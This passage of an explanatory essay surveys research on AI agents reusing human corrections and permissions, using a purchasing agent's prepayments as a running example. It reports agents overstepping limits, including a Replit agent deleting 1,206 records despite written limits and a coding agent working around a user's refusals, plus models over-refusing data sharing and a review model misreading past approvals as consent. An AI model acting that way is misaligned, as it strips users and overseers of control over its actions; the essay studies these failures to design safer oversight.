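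The university could apply the same idea to drafts. The agent would prepare a payment without sending it, and a model would check the draft for the known error. If the model found the error, the agent would redraft the payment using the rule. But the model would sometimes flag a correct draft, and applying the rule might then introduce an error. The original gate avoids this problem only because it has data on which attempts succeeded.

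### What SynAct achieved

Liu and colleagues tested SynAct with four small or medium-sized models on four benchmarks, which makes 16 settings. They repeated the whole process ten times in each, with the expert revising the rule after seeing the errors that remained. They also gave the same expert to rival methods, including ACE, whose playbook was in the agent's input for every task. These are the average percentages of tasks solved by the four models:

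| Benchmark | No guidance | ACE | SynAct, first rule | SynAct, best of ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 57.5 | 56.7 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Crafting game | 20.4 | 24.1 | 26.7 | 31.5 |
| Shell commands | 19.8 | 20.6 | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Retail customer service | 17.9 | 18.3 | 26.2 | 28.8 |

The best rules raised the success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points across all 16 settings. But these were the rules with the highest of ten test scores in each setting, so some of that gain is luck. Even the unaided agents' scores varied by 3.4 to 8.5 points between measurements. The average gain from the first rule, 8.3 points, is a fairer estimate of what a new user could expect.

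Showing guidance on every task sometimes seriously hurt performance. ReasoningBank, a rival method that retrieves lessons from past attempts, lowered Gemma 3 4B's score on database queries from 47.6% to 30.0%. Even SynAct's own rule changed 32 to 36 answers from right to wrong when Liu and colleagues showed it on every database task. With the gate, it caused no such errors, because the agent never sees the rule on a task it has already solved.

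This also means a gated rule cannot lower the score, so an improvement in all 16 settings is less impressive than it sounds. The rival methods had no success check or second attempt in the main comparison. When Liu and colleagues added the same gate to ACE's playbook in 12 settings, the score rose by 4.6 points, compared with 8.2 for SynAct. More than half of SynAct's advantage over no guidance could therefore come from the gate, and the rest from a better rule.

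The mutual-information score seems to matter less. In the final version of the experiment, choosing decisions at random, by the variety of actions or by success worked about as well, and all four methods produced average gains of 6.6 to 7.6 points after one round. Liu and colleagues explain that when one mistake dominates, any reasonable selection will include it. The choice mattered more in a variant where the agent could still consult the expert while working on test tasks. Of 138 customer-service tasks that went to the expert, the agent solved 24 when the expert corrected the decision with the highest mutual information, and 14 when the expert corrected the one with the most varied actions.

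The expert in all these tests was another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in the main experiment the agent had access to it only during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker expert, wrote worse rules, and the average gain on tasks where the gate showed the rule fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points. Sonnet wrote one rule recommending an action that the evidence showed was a mistake, but the gate never showed that rule to the agent.

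Nobody has tested how well a person would do the same job. The 49 decisions from the crafting game came to about 27,000 characters, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Liu and colleagues expect a person to read them in minutes, but writing a good rule could take much longer. Still, the expert has to respond only once per round, while ACE used 100 calls to the expert and ReasoningBank used 50. However, SynAct used about eight times as many tokens on the agent's own practice runs.

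ACE gained only about one point in this comparison, far less than the 17 points measured by Zhang and colleagues, who used a much larger model. A small model may have trouble using a long playbook. Liu and colleagues also ran ACE through the practice tasks only once, and they had an interest in their own method doing better.

### Reusing support agents' answers

An organisation may already have thousands of corrections in its support records. *SkillEvo* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 help requests from Tencent Cloud customers that human staff had taken over from the company's AI agent. It used the staff's answers to revise nine "skills", which are sets of instruction and reference files that the agent loads for questions about a particular product.

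Many of these answers are useless to an AI agent, so a language model first checks whether the human solved the problem and whether the agent could reuse the solution. It keeps answers that explain a business rule, describe how a product behaves, say where to find a setting, or give a simple step that customers can take themselves. It rejects replies in which the human only passes the request on or asks for more details, and investigations that need internal tools.

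Another prompt extracts the reusable facts and leaves out details of the case, such as a customer's refund or account number. It has to be strict, because one customer's refund doesn't entitle the next customer to the same amount. From the university's finance records, it would keep "use the supplier's registered bank account" but leave out "I've approved this one" and "send it to me".

The method then tests the agent with a simulated customer based on each request. When the agent fails, a model compares the agent's answers with the human's to look for the cause. The agent may have lacked a fact, a tool or permission, or the test may have been faulty. The method changes the skill only if the agent lacked a fact. If the purchasing agent failed because it had no access to the supplier register, adding another line about suppliers to the skill would not help.

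In one example, a customer asked when a renewed data package would take effect. The agent said that the new allowance would be available immediately. According to the human's answer, renewal extended the package's validity, and the new allowance would arrive only after the current period ended. SkillEvo added this rule to the reference file. In a repeat of the test, the agent answered correctly and its score rose from 10 to 92 out of 100.

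Yan and colleagues revised the skills using the earliest three-quarters of the requests for each product, then tested the revised skills on the rest. The agent solved 30.0% of requests before the revisions, 59.4% after one round and 81.8% after four. Testing with single questions instead of conversations raised the share to only 66.4%, because many errors appeared only when the customer asked a follow-up question. When a model revised the skills without any test results, the share still reached 59.2% after the first round, so the conversations account for the later gains but not the first one.

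The test used only requests that had gone to human staff, about 40% of them at the start of the conversation, so the result does not show that the agent can solve 82% of all requests. Simulated customers asked the questions and a language model judged the answers, although its verdicts matched experts' more than 90% of the time on a sample.

Revising the skills also broke things that had worked. Between 21% and 28% of the requests the agent had solved in one round failed in the next, though some of this may be random variation between conversations. The most relevant safeguard is a separate model that compares each new version with both the original and the previous one. It rejects a revision that deletes an established fact or replaces an exact price, limit or version number with vague advice, and it flags repetitive sections for merging. Without these controls, the files grew by 16.2% instead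 of 2.8%, and the agent solved 78.6% of requests instead of 81.8%. A person must still approve every new version before customers see it, since one wrong rule could mislead everyone who asks about that product.

### Rules in the input or changes to the weights

An organisation can also use corrections to train the model. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), for example, trains small models on an expert model's written criticism of their actions. The expert model normally had access to the correct actions and the criteria for success. Removing this information lowered the trained models' success by 7.5% on average, while shortening the expert model's instructions usually made little difference. The quality of a correction depends on what the expert knows about the task, whether the correction is turned into a rule or used for training.

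A written rule costs little to introduce, but it adds slightly to the cost of every input because the model has to process it each time. Reusing earlier computation reduces this cost. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with GPT-5.1, the service had already processed 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. Training the model instead moves most of the cost to the start and leaves room in the input for other things, but it requires computing equipment and new safety tests.

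Rules are also easier to undo than training. If the deposit rule is wrong, the finance office can delete it before the next order. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists the lack of a reliable way to reverse errors as a drawback of repeated training. A developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but this also removes everything the model has learned since. The university may also be able to keep its rules when it changes models, since Tablan and colleagues found that one model could use a memory that another had built.

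The finance office can read a rule and see who approved it, but it can find out what a model learned from training only by testing it. Even with a written rule, the agent may not follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that used Mem0 to remember users' corrections, and the agents still violated 57.5% of the preferences that applied to their tasks. Zhou and colleagues' system turns corrections into rules that state when they apply, and adds an automatic check where possible. The deposit rule would suit this approach, since ordinary software can compare two account numbers.

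*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using an agent that ran on Qwen3.5-9B. The agent worked through 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single code repository or database, and learned from its own attempts and automatic feedback. One version put records of earlier attempts in the agent's input, others used the attempts to train the model, and some did both. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it.

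Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. The best version that used only the input reached 49.4%, a larger gain than training alone produced. Adding reinforcement learning raised the success rate slightly, to 51.6%.

The agent also looked things up less when it had past attempts in its input, presumably because it was already familiar with the environment. But it often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying its work too. Reinforcement learning partly restored these checks without bringing back the extra lookups. A purchasing agent with a hundred successful orders in its input might similarly stop checking bank accounts. These results come from one small model and raw records of its attempts, so experts' rules might have a different effect.

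*Position* (2026), a paper on memory for agents that keep learning, also argues for combining the two. Long inputs are expensive and can make a model perform worse, and a model whose weights never change cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its work. The university could sensibly keep deposit limits and supplier lists in writing, where staff can change them the same day, and train the agent in habits that should outlast any particular limit, such as checking an account before paying into it.

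## Whether an answer carries over to a new case

The finance office can compare thirty corrections to see what the faulty deposits had in common. The agent often gets only one answer from the lab manager, and many different rules would have produced that answer.

### How many rules fit one answer

Suppose the purchasing agent describes every prepayment by five yes-or-no features. For the $1,800 antibody, all five were "yes": the company was reputable, nobody else had the product in stock, the price was below $2,000, an experiment was waiting, and the order was for a consumable rather than equipment. The manager allowed the payment.

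Assume that her rule is a conjunction, which means that she allows a prepayment when certain features are all present and ignores the rest. Each feature is then either required or ignored, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit her answer. They range from "prepay anything" to "prepay only when all five features are present". (A conjunction could also require that a feature be absent, but her yes to an order with all five rules that out.)

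Next month a reagent supplier asks for a $400 deposit. The order matches the first in four of the five features, but two other companies also stock the reagent. Of the 32 rules, the 16 that require a sole supplier forbid the deposit, and the other 16 allow it. If the agent asks the manager, her answer will rule out half of the rules, whether it is yes or no. Five such contrasting cases, each differing from the first order in a different feature, would identify her rule.

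Cases that differ in more ways are harder to learn from. If the reagent supplier were also unknown to the laboratory, a no would leave 24 rules, because either difference could explain it, while a yes would leave 8. The share of the 32 rules that allow an order with k differences is 1/2^k. If the agent considers all the rules equally likely, this is also the probability that the stored answer holds, which is 50% for one difference, 25% for two and about 3% for five. But the rules are not equally likely, since a manager probably cares more about a company's reputation than about whether she is buying a consumable. The agent therefore also needs some idea of what managers usually care about.

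The agent needs such assumptions. Five yes-or-no features describe 32 possible orders, and if a rule could allow or forbid each order independently, there would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. An answer about one order would eliminate half of them, but exactly half of the remaining rules would allow any given other order, so the agent would learn nothing about the next case. Plaut and colleagues' proofs require local generalisation for the same reason.

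The manager also gave a reason when she said, "Fine, they're reputable." If the agent takes being reputable as one of her requirements, 16 rules remain, as many as after a contrasting case, and the agent didn't have to ask another question. If it takes being reputable as her only requirement, one rule remains, which lets the agent prepay a reputable company any amount for anything. The first reading is safer because people who give a reason often leave out conditions they take for granted.

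A reason can also reveal a feature that the agent had not recorded. If the manager had written "Fine, the grant runs out on Friday", none of the 32 rules would have included the deadline, and no contrast among the five features would have revealed it. The agent can combine the two methods by asking, "Would you have agreed if another company had it in stock?" The manager can answer in a word, and the agent doesn't have to wait for such an order to arrive.

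### The same case, the same rule and a new case

An answer can carry over in three ways, which need separate tests. In the simplest case, the same order comes up again. If the manager hasn't changed her mind, the agent only has to find her earlier answer and follow it. Tablan and colleagues mostly measured this case, using repeated banking requests.

A second test keeps the rule but changes the words. The stored note might allow prepayment to "reputable suppliers", while the new request mentions "a well-regarded vendor that wants its money up front". In the third test, which an agent could fail even if it always passes the first two, the agent has to infer why the manager answered as she did. For example, a reputable company might offer a discount on a year of software if the laboratory pays in advance. The manager's earlier answer probably extends to the software if she approved the antibody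 because she trusted the supplier to deliver, but it does not if she approved it because the experiment could not wait.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used a similar series of tests for facts. They compared how well a model generalises from documents in its input and from fine-tuning, which is further training that changes its weights. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could not already know the facts. For example, "gruds" might be a type of "abmes", and abmes might be "rony", just as dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded.

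The easiest questions rephrased a fact from the documents. Others reversed a fact (abmes include gruds) or combined two (gruds are rony). The hardest were about categories for which the documents gave only one fact, the larger category each belonged to. The model did somewhat better on rephrased facts with the documents in its input than after fine-tuning, much better on reversals and combinations, and only very slightly better on the hardest questions. The difference was largest in another test, which used descriptions of invented celebrities. Given only a description, the model almost never picked the right name after fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, but it nearly always did with the same sentences in its input.

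Fine-tuning did much better when Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents and write out rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the training data. The model fine-tuned on this data often did better than the one that had the documents in its input.

This suggests that the university should keep related answers and facts together in the agent's input. Suppose the finance office has forbidden prepayments to any subsidiary of a certain company, and the supplier register lists the reagent supplier as one. An agent with both in its input will probably infer that it can't prepay the reagent supplier, but one that learned them separately in training might not, unless the training data also stated that conclusion.

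The experiment used a model from 2024 and tested a simpler kind of inference than the agent needs. Every conclusion in the experiment followed logically from the documents, but the manager's rule can't be deduced from her single yes.

### Predicting permissions from past decisions

Permissions are an especially risky kind of answer to carry over, but an agent that asks before using every piece of data will soon annoy its user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether a program could predict people's decisions from their earlier ones. The researchers asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person saw 20 requests, such as one to retrieve last year's tax details, and decided which data the assistant could share with which tool. The options were to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but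 ask next time, or never share.

To predict these decisions, the researchers gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the person's age group, education, attitudes to AI and privacy, and earlier decisions. They also used collaborative filtering, which predicted the person's decisions from those of participants who had decided similarly. They gave the model the most confident of these predictions as further evidence, then tested it on requests they had held back.

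The model was right 66.9% of the time without any of the person's own decisions, 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier requests, and 85.1% with the full history of 4 to 16 requests. One request could involve several pieces of data, so even one to four requests may have contained quite a few decisions.

People chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time. The model without a history, which was the starting point, scored slightly lower than that, though it refused to share most of the data that people wanted to keep private.

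An accuracy of 85.1% means about three errors in 20 decisions. On average, one of the three is a decision to share something the person would never share, and two are decisions to withhold something she would always share. In an error of the first kind, the purchasing agent might give the laboratory's bank details to the wrong company.

Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy on the 25.9% of decisions where the model was confident. (Their introduction gives 74.1% instead of 25.9%, but that is the share the model left undecided.) Out of 100 decisions, an assistant that acted only when confident would make 26, get one or two of them wrong, and ask about the other 74. If it also made those 74 itself, it would get about 82% of them right.

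The model did best where people agreed with each other. It predicted every decision about fitness goals but only 59.1% of those about payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the sharing that people would have allowed. It also did worse for people who were strict in some areas of life and relaxed in others. Its average accuracy was 69.7% for the fifth of participants whose decisions were hardest to predict.

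These results cover only decisions that people were willing to make permanent. On average, participants chose "always" for 34% of the data and "never" for 11%. For the rest, they asked the assistant to check again, and Wu and colleagues left those answers out of the prediction test because they don't express a standing rule. Someone who chooses "yes, but ask me next time" doesn't want her answer to carry over, even if a model could accurately predict her next one.

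### Following the user or protecting her

Accuracy in this study means agreement with people's choices, and people often allowed too much. In a quarter of the requests, the assistant also asked for data the task did not need. When participants mistook such data for necessary, they shared it 78% of the time, and a model that learned perfectly from these decisions would share it too.

In another study from November 2025, *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Huawei collected privacy statements from 307 people. Each statement briefly described what the person was willing to share, and could include general attitudes or exact rules, such as sharing location only for navigation. The same people made 14,682 decisions about whether well-known phone apps could use things such as their camera, contacts and location. Language models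 then decided the same requests, with and without the person's statement.

The statements helped only a little. With them, GPT-4o's agreement with individual decisions rose from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral Medium 3's rose from 67.4% to 69.9%. The effect varied widely between people, from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 33. The largest gains tended to come from people who had a firm view and acted on it, while some of the losses came from people who had described themselves as cautious and then allowed nearly everything, or the reverse. These results suggest a limit to what a reason can add, although the statements are not reasons for particular decisions. If the manager says she cares only about reputation and then refuses a reputable supplier, her stated reason will mislead the agent.

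Groschupp and colleagues also tried adding up to eight of each person's past decisions to GPT-4o's input. Agreement fell by about one point, and the model refused more requests. But Wu and colleagues had found a large gain from a short history. Their model started with much less information about each person, so a few decisions helped more, and it could use data from similar people. Most of the phone decisions also gave only an app and a permission, not a purpose, so a past yes to a map app's use of the camera gives a model few features to compare with the next case.

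In six of the phone scenarios, the researchers judged that the app did not need what it asked for. Participants granted 45% of these requests. GPT-4o, given their statements, refused 87% of them, so making it agree with users more closely would have made it less safe by the researchers' standard. The statements did make Mistral less safe in these six scenarios, where the share of decisions that allowed access the user had refused rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. Across all requests, such errors became rarer.

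There is a good case for following the user anyway. The data are hers, she may have a purpose that the scenario doesn't mention, and the researchers decided which requests were unneeded. If an agent replaces her decisions with better ones, someone else has to define "better", usually the developer.

The case for protecting the user is that she makes many of her choices without much thought. People approve requests because they are busy or recognise the app's name. When participants read GPT-4o's explanation for a decision they had disagreed with, they accepted it 49% of the time. The rate was 60% when they had allowed access and the model refused, but only 27% when they had refused and the model allowed it. People may prefer more protection on reflection, but the model's argument may also have persuaded them. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a correct explanation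 from a persuasive one. An agent that stored these revised answers as the user's preferences might be storing its own opinions.

The agent can ask the user instead of either obeying or overruling her. If it wrongly withholds data, she can correct it as soon as she notices, but she can't get back data it wrongly shares. The agent can therefore apply her past refusals without checking, but ask again when a past approval would cover something that looks unnecessary. If a lab manager has approved twenty prepayments in a row without opening the quotations, the agent should not conclude that she would approve one to an account that doesn't match the supplier register. It should point out the mismatch and wait for her answer.

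This caution can make an agent refuse requests the user would allow. In one setting, Groschupp and colleagues let GPT-4o allow a request only when it was completely confident, but refuse one when it was at least 50% confident. It decided 64% of requests by itself and never allowed anything the user had refused, but 30% of its decisions were refusals of something the user had allowed. An agent that asked about all of those requests instead would interrupt people often.

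### Answers applied too widely

Language models often over-generalise, and they did so before agents had long memories. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave a small model, Mistral 7B, 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations. One was to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. That instruction applies to a request to write a queue in Python, but not to a question about when the Haitian revolution began, or to a closer one about which C++ libraries are good for trees.

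The obvious method is to put the feedback in the model's input and tell the model to use it only where relevant. This worked well where the feedback applied, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. The researchers' own method, C3PO, trains the model instead. GPT-4 first thinks up requests that the feedback covers and near misses that it doesn't. The small model answers them all, then revises its answers to the covered requests in line with the feedback. Training minimises

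preference loss on covered requests + λ₁ × copying loss on unrelated requests + λ₂ × copying loss on near misses.

The first term is high when the model doesn't favour its revised answers over the originals. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, are high when the model departs from its original answers.

In the results below, a score of 1 in the middle column would mean the model followed the feedback much better than before wherever it applied. The last column measures how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply, so the ideal score is 0.

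| Method | Improvement where the feedback applied | Change where it did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the input | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the input, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on covered requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Telling the model to reason about relevance first made it more cautious everywhere, including where the feedback applied. Only C3PO kept most of the benefit while avoiding most of the unwanted change. The near misses show the model where the rule stops, as the reagent deposit does in the feature count. But GPT-4 generated them from one sentence of feedback, so if it misunderstood what the person meant, training would build that misunderstanding into the model's weights.

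Lampinen and colleagues found that models use information in their input more flexibly than information from training, but Stephan and colleagues found that a sentence in the input can influence every answer, even unrelated ones. When a model is trained on an answer instead, how widely it applies that answer depends more on the training examples. Lampinen and colleagues widened the range by adding conclusions to the training data, and Stephan and colleagues narrowed it by adding near misses. A developer who trains an agent on the manager's answers would need both kinds of addition.

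### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

Current models still apply preferences too widely. Several benchmarks from 2026 test for this in assistants that remember what users like. *OP-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier tests rewarded an assistant for using its memory, so it could score well even when its answers didn't fit what the user needed. *OP-Bench* covers three kinds of excessive personalization, which *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) lists as irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them). *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether assistants remember a preference and whether they can decide when and how to use it.

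A model can usually recall a user's preference that is already in its input, but it may still apply that preference where it doesn't belong. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models profiles of users who liked, for example, jokes, emojis or the nickname "Rambo". All ten models listed every preference when asked. The models then wrote formal messages on the users' behalf to recipients such as a tax official or a loan officer. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Jokes were inappropriate in these messages, though some other preferences, such as bold formatting, could still be appropriate.

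The ten models used between 38% and 86% of the preferences that they should have left out. The model with the lowest rate, a small one from Mistral, also left out half of those that did belong. Yoon and colleagues then told four of the larger models to use only the preferences that suited the task:

| Model | Suitable preferences used | Unsuitable preferences used | Suitable, with the instruction | Unsuitable, with the instruction |
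|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

The instruction removed most of the errors for Gemini and Claude with little downside, so these models could often identify which preferences were out of place but didn't check unless told to. Yoon and colleagues call the instruction an incomplete solution, which is fair, since even the best result leaves one unsuitable preference in eight. The test was also easy in a sense, because the researchers kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed. For example, it's clear without knowing a user well that a tax official shouldn't receive jokes.

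*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) is a harder test with newer models. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but one circumstance differs, such as who the purchase is for or how much time there is, so the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two situations. This is the contrasting case from the feature count, except that nobody tells the model the second answer, and it has to infer from the situation that the preference no longer fits.

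In one pair of situations, a coffee drinker at a market stall wanted advice on what to buy and had a stored preference for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. When the user's wristband had enough credit, Claude Opus 5 sensibly recommended the hand-poured coffee. When the credit covered only coffee from a self-serve urn, Claude told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. It treated the preference as a requirement and gave up on helping the user choose something at the stall.

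The models did fairly well when they could choose from four written replies. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations for 66.4% of pairs and GPT-6 Astra for 57.9%, but Grok 4.6 did so for only 23.6%. When the eight models wrote their own answers, they got both situations right in only 3.6 to 18.3% of pairs. They used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92% of pairs. Shortening the list of remembered preferences from 16 to 5 did not reliably help the models choose. A stricter instruction raised the share of pairs GPT-6 Astra got right with its own answers from 17.9% to 26.8%, a much smaller improvement than Gemini and Claude made in the formal messages.

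The written-answer scores are probably somewhat too harsh. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one option if the user is alone and another if she has company, although an unsure agent should often answer that way. The language model that judged the answers also sometimes detected a preference in answers from models that had never been given it. Still, all eight models made the same error in most pairs, which the judge's mistakes can't easily explain.

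Better retrieval wouldn't fix this error. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, it marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs, because the situations differed only in circumstances it wasn't given. Similarly, a search for notes about prepayment will find the manager's approval whenever a supplier wants money in advance, whether or not the approval applies. Showing the agent the note may even hurt its performance, much as lessons shown on every task lowered some agents' scores in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

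Lu and colleagues hypothesize that models do better at choosing than at writing because a list of options may remind them that they can set the preference aside. This suggests a more promising approach, in which a developer has the purchasing agent list its options before it acts, including "do not apply the stored answer" and "ask". The agent could also compare the new order with the one the manager approved, feature by feature, and ask her about any differences. For the reagent deposit, it might write, "You approved prepayment when nobody else had the antibody. Two other companies stock this reagent. May I still pay the $400?"

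## Wrong, conflicting, expired and planted answers

Suppose the lab manager answers "yes" to the question about the $400 deposit. The agent can rely on her answer only if she read the question, understood it and had the authority to decide. People often approve agents' requests without reading them closely, and may read them even less closely as the number of requests grows.

### How carefully people read

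Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were harmful. To measure attention, someone has to plant requests that users should refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

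In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in auto mode comparing well. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

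People's own accounts also suggest that attention fades. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers consider an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

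Repetition is not the only cause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those a model had flagged. A third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money.

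The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about. The first group approved 40% and the second 46%. Including actions that ran automatically, an average of 4.2 of the seven unrequested actions went ahead in the third group and 2.8 in the first. The third group saw 10.9 requests per person, compared with 18 for the first, so the number of requests can't explain the difference, and the study doesn't show what does. No real money was at stake, and Yan assigned some of the third group's members without randomisation, although the result was similar without them.

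People also approve requests that leave out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it asked, "Release payment 4471?" A better question is, "May I pay $400, which we can't recover, to an account that isn't on the supplier register?"

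Inattention makes an answer much less valuable. In the earlier example, a new supplier had a 5% chance of costing the laboratory $200, so an answer from a manager who recognised every bad supplier was worth $10. If she recognised only 13.6% of them, her answer would be worth $1.36, and at 5% it would be worth 50 cents. The agent would also learn very little from her approval. Even if she never refused a good supplier, a "yes" at the 13.6% rate would lower the chance of a bad supplier only from 5% to 4.3%.

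A lab manager may be much better at judging payments than the testers were at judging commands. But if more questions make her less attentive, each unnecessary question also reduces the value of her later answers. A fixed cost per question, such as the $15 used earlier, does not include this loss.

### What a permission should record

Suppose the manager approves the $1,800 antibody payment in March, and the agent stores only "The lab manager approved prepayment." In April, the agent finds the note and pays the $400 reagent deposit without asking. The reagent arrives, so nobody objects. In June, the agent pays $6,000 in advance for a centrifuge. By the following spring, the manager has moved to another university, but the agent is still making payments on her authority. She approved one payment, but the agent treated her approval as standing permission because nothing in the note ruled out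 the later ones.

A complete record would have stopped the agent in April:

| What to record | Entry for the antibody | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave permission | The lab manager, who may approve up to $2,000 | The agent accepts approval from someone with no authority |
| What she saw | The company, its account number, the price and a warning that the payment is not refundable | The agent assumes she accepted a risk she didn't know about |
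| Which action it covers | One payment of $1,800 to that account for this order | The agent pays for the reagent or the centrifuge |
| When it ends | After the payment, or on Friday if the agent hasn't paid by then | The agent uses the permission a year later |

In *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a guest article for Biometric Update, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes how to enforce such a record. In his example, an employee asks an agent to get her access to a dashboard. Her confirmation lets the agent submit one request for one dashboard, and expires if unused. If the connection fails and the agent submits the same request again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. This would keep a purchasing agent from paying a supplier twice when it retries.

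The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. Vuppala recommends that approving riskier requests require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a fingerprint. A separate service then reads the approved details from the record, not from the agent. Before acting, it checks that the approver still has authority and that Emily is still eligible, and the process pauses if her job has changed. The laboratory's payment software could make the same checks and stop if, for example, the supplier's bank account had changed since the manager approved the payment.

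Even a model built to check permissions can read an earlier approval too broadly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted. The reviewing model let through 17% of this small sample, or about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. The purchasing agent made the same error in April.

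Approving the same thing many times doesn't necessarily create a standing permission either. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. Yan suggests using repeated decisions only to propose a narrower rule, which the user then confirms. After several deposits to one company, the agent might ask the manager, "May I pay this company deposits of up to $500 until the end of December?"

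An agent also needs to know the scope of a refusal. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the person could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the lab manager refuses a bank transfer to a new supplier, she might object to paying by bank transfer or to paying before delivery. If the agent then pays by card before delivery, it respects the first objection but not the second. The agent should record her reason, or ask for it if she gave none, before trying another way to pay.

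### Approved steps and unapproved outcomes

Even a perfect record of individual permissions may not show their combined effect. Suppose the manager approves a new supplier on Monday and a $400 deposit on Tuesday. On Wednesday she agrees to make the order monthly, and on Thursday she agrees to cancel the old supplier's contract because it duplicates the new one. Each request makes sense given the one before, but by Friday the laboratory depends on a single supplier that it has to pay in advance, and nobody has asked her whether she wants that.

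Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, objects to systems that ask people to approve individual operations, because a record of 47 approvals might not show where they lead. In his main example, an investor spent days building software with an agent from the company Replit, and on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records. This example fits the objection only partly, because the investor had written limits in capital letters and the agent also seems to have ignored them.

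Huang's remedy is to ask the user to approve the end state first. The purchasing agent would write, "I plan to replace our reagent supplier with one that requires payment in advance, at $400 a month. Is that what you want?" People may also examine a proposal like this more carefully. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, though, so the difference doesn't prove that users read them more closely.

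Approving the outcome can't replace approving every step. The manager may accept the plan before anyone knows that the supplier's bank account doesn't match the register, and plans often change once work begins. So the agent can get approval for the outcome, ask again before irreversible steps, and compare the results so far with the plan. It would stop on Thursday if the plan hadn't mentioned cancelling the old contract.

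### When two people disagree

The agent may also receive conflicting answers. Suppose that on Monday the lab manager allows a deposit to the reagent supplier, and on Tuesday a finance officer tells the agent not to prepay that company. The agent could follow the person whose role gives them authority, follow the later answer, or ask again.

Precedence by role follows how the university already divides responsibility. If the finance office decides how laboratories may pay, its answer applies whether it came first or second. Everyone can predict the result, and nobody can overturn a rule just by sending a later message. But a role covers only some questions. The finance officer can forbid the deposit but has no say in whether the experiment can wait, and a senior person may know less about the supplier than a junior one.

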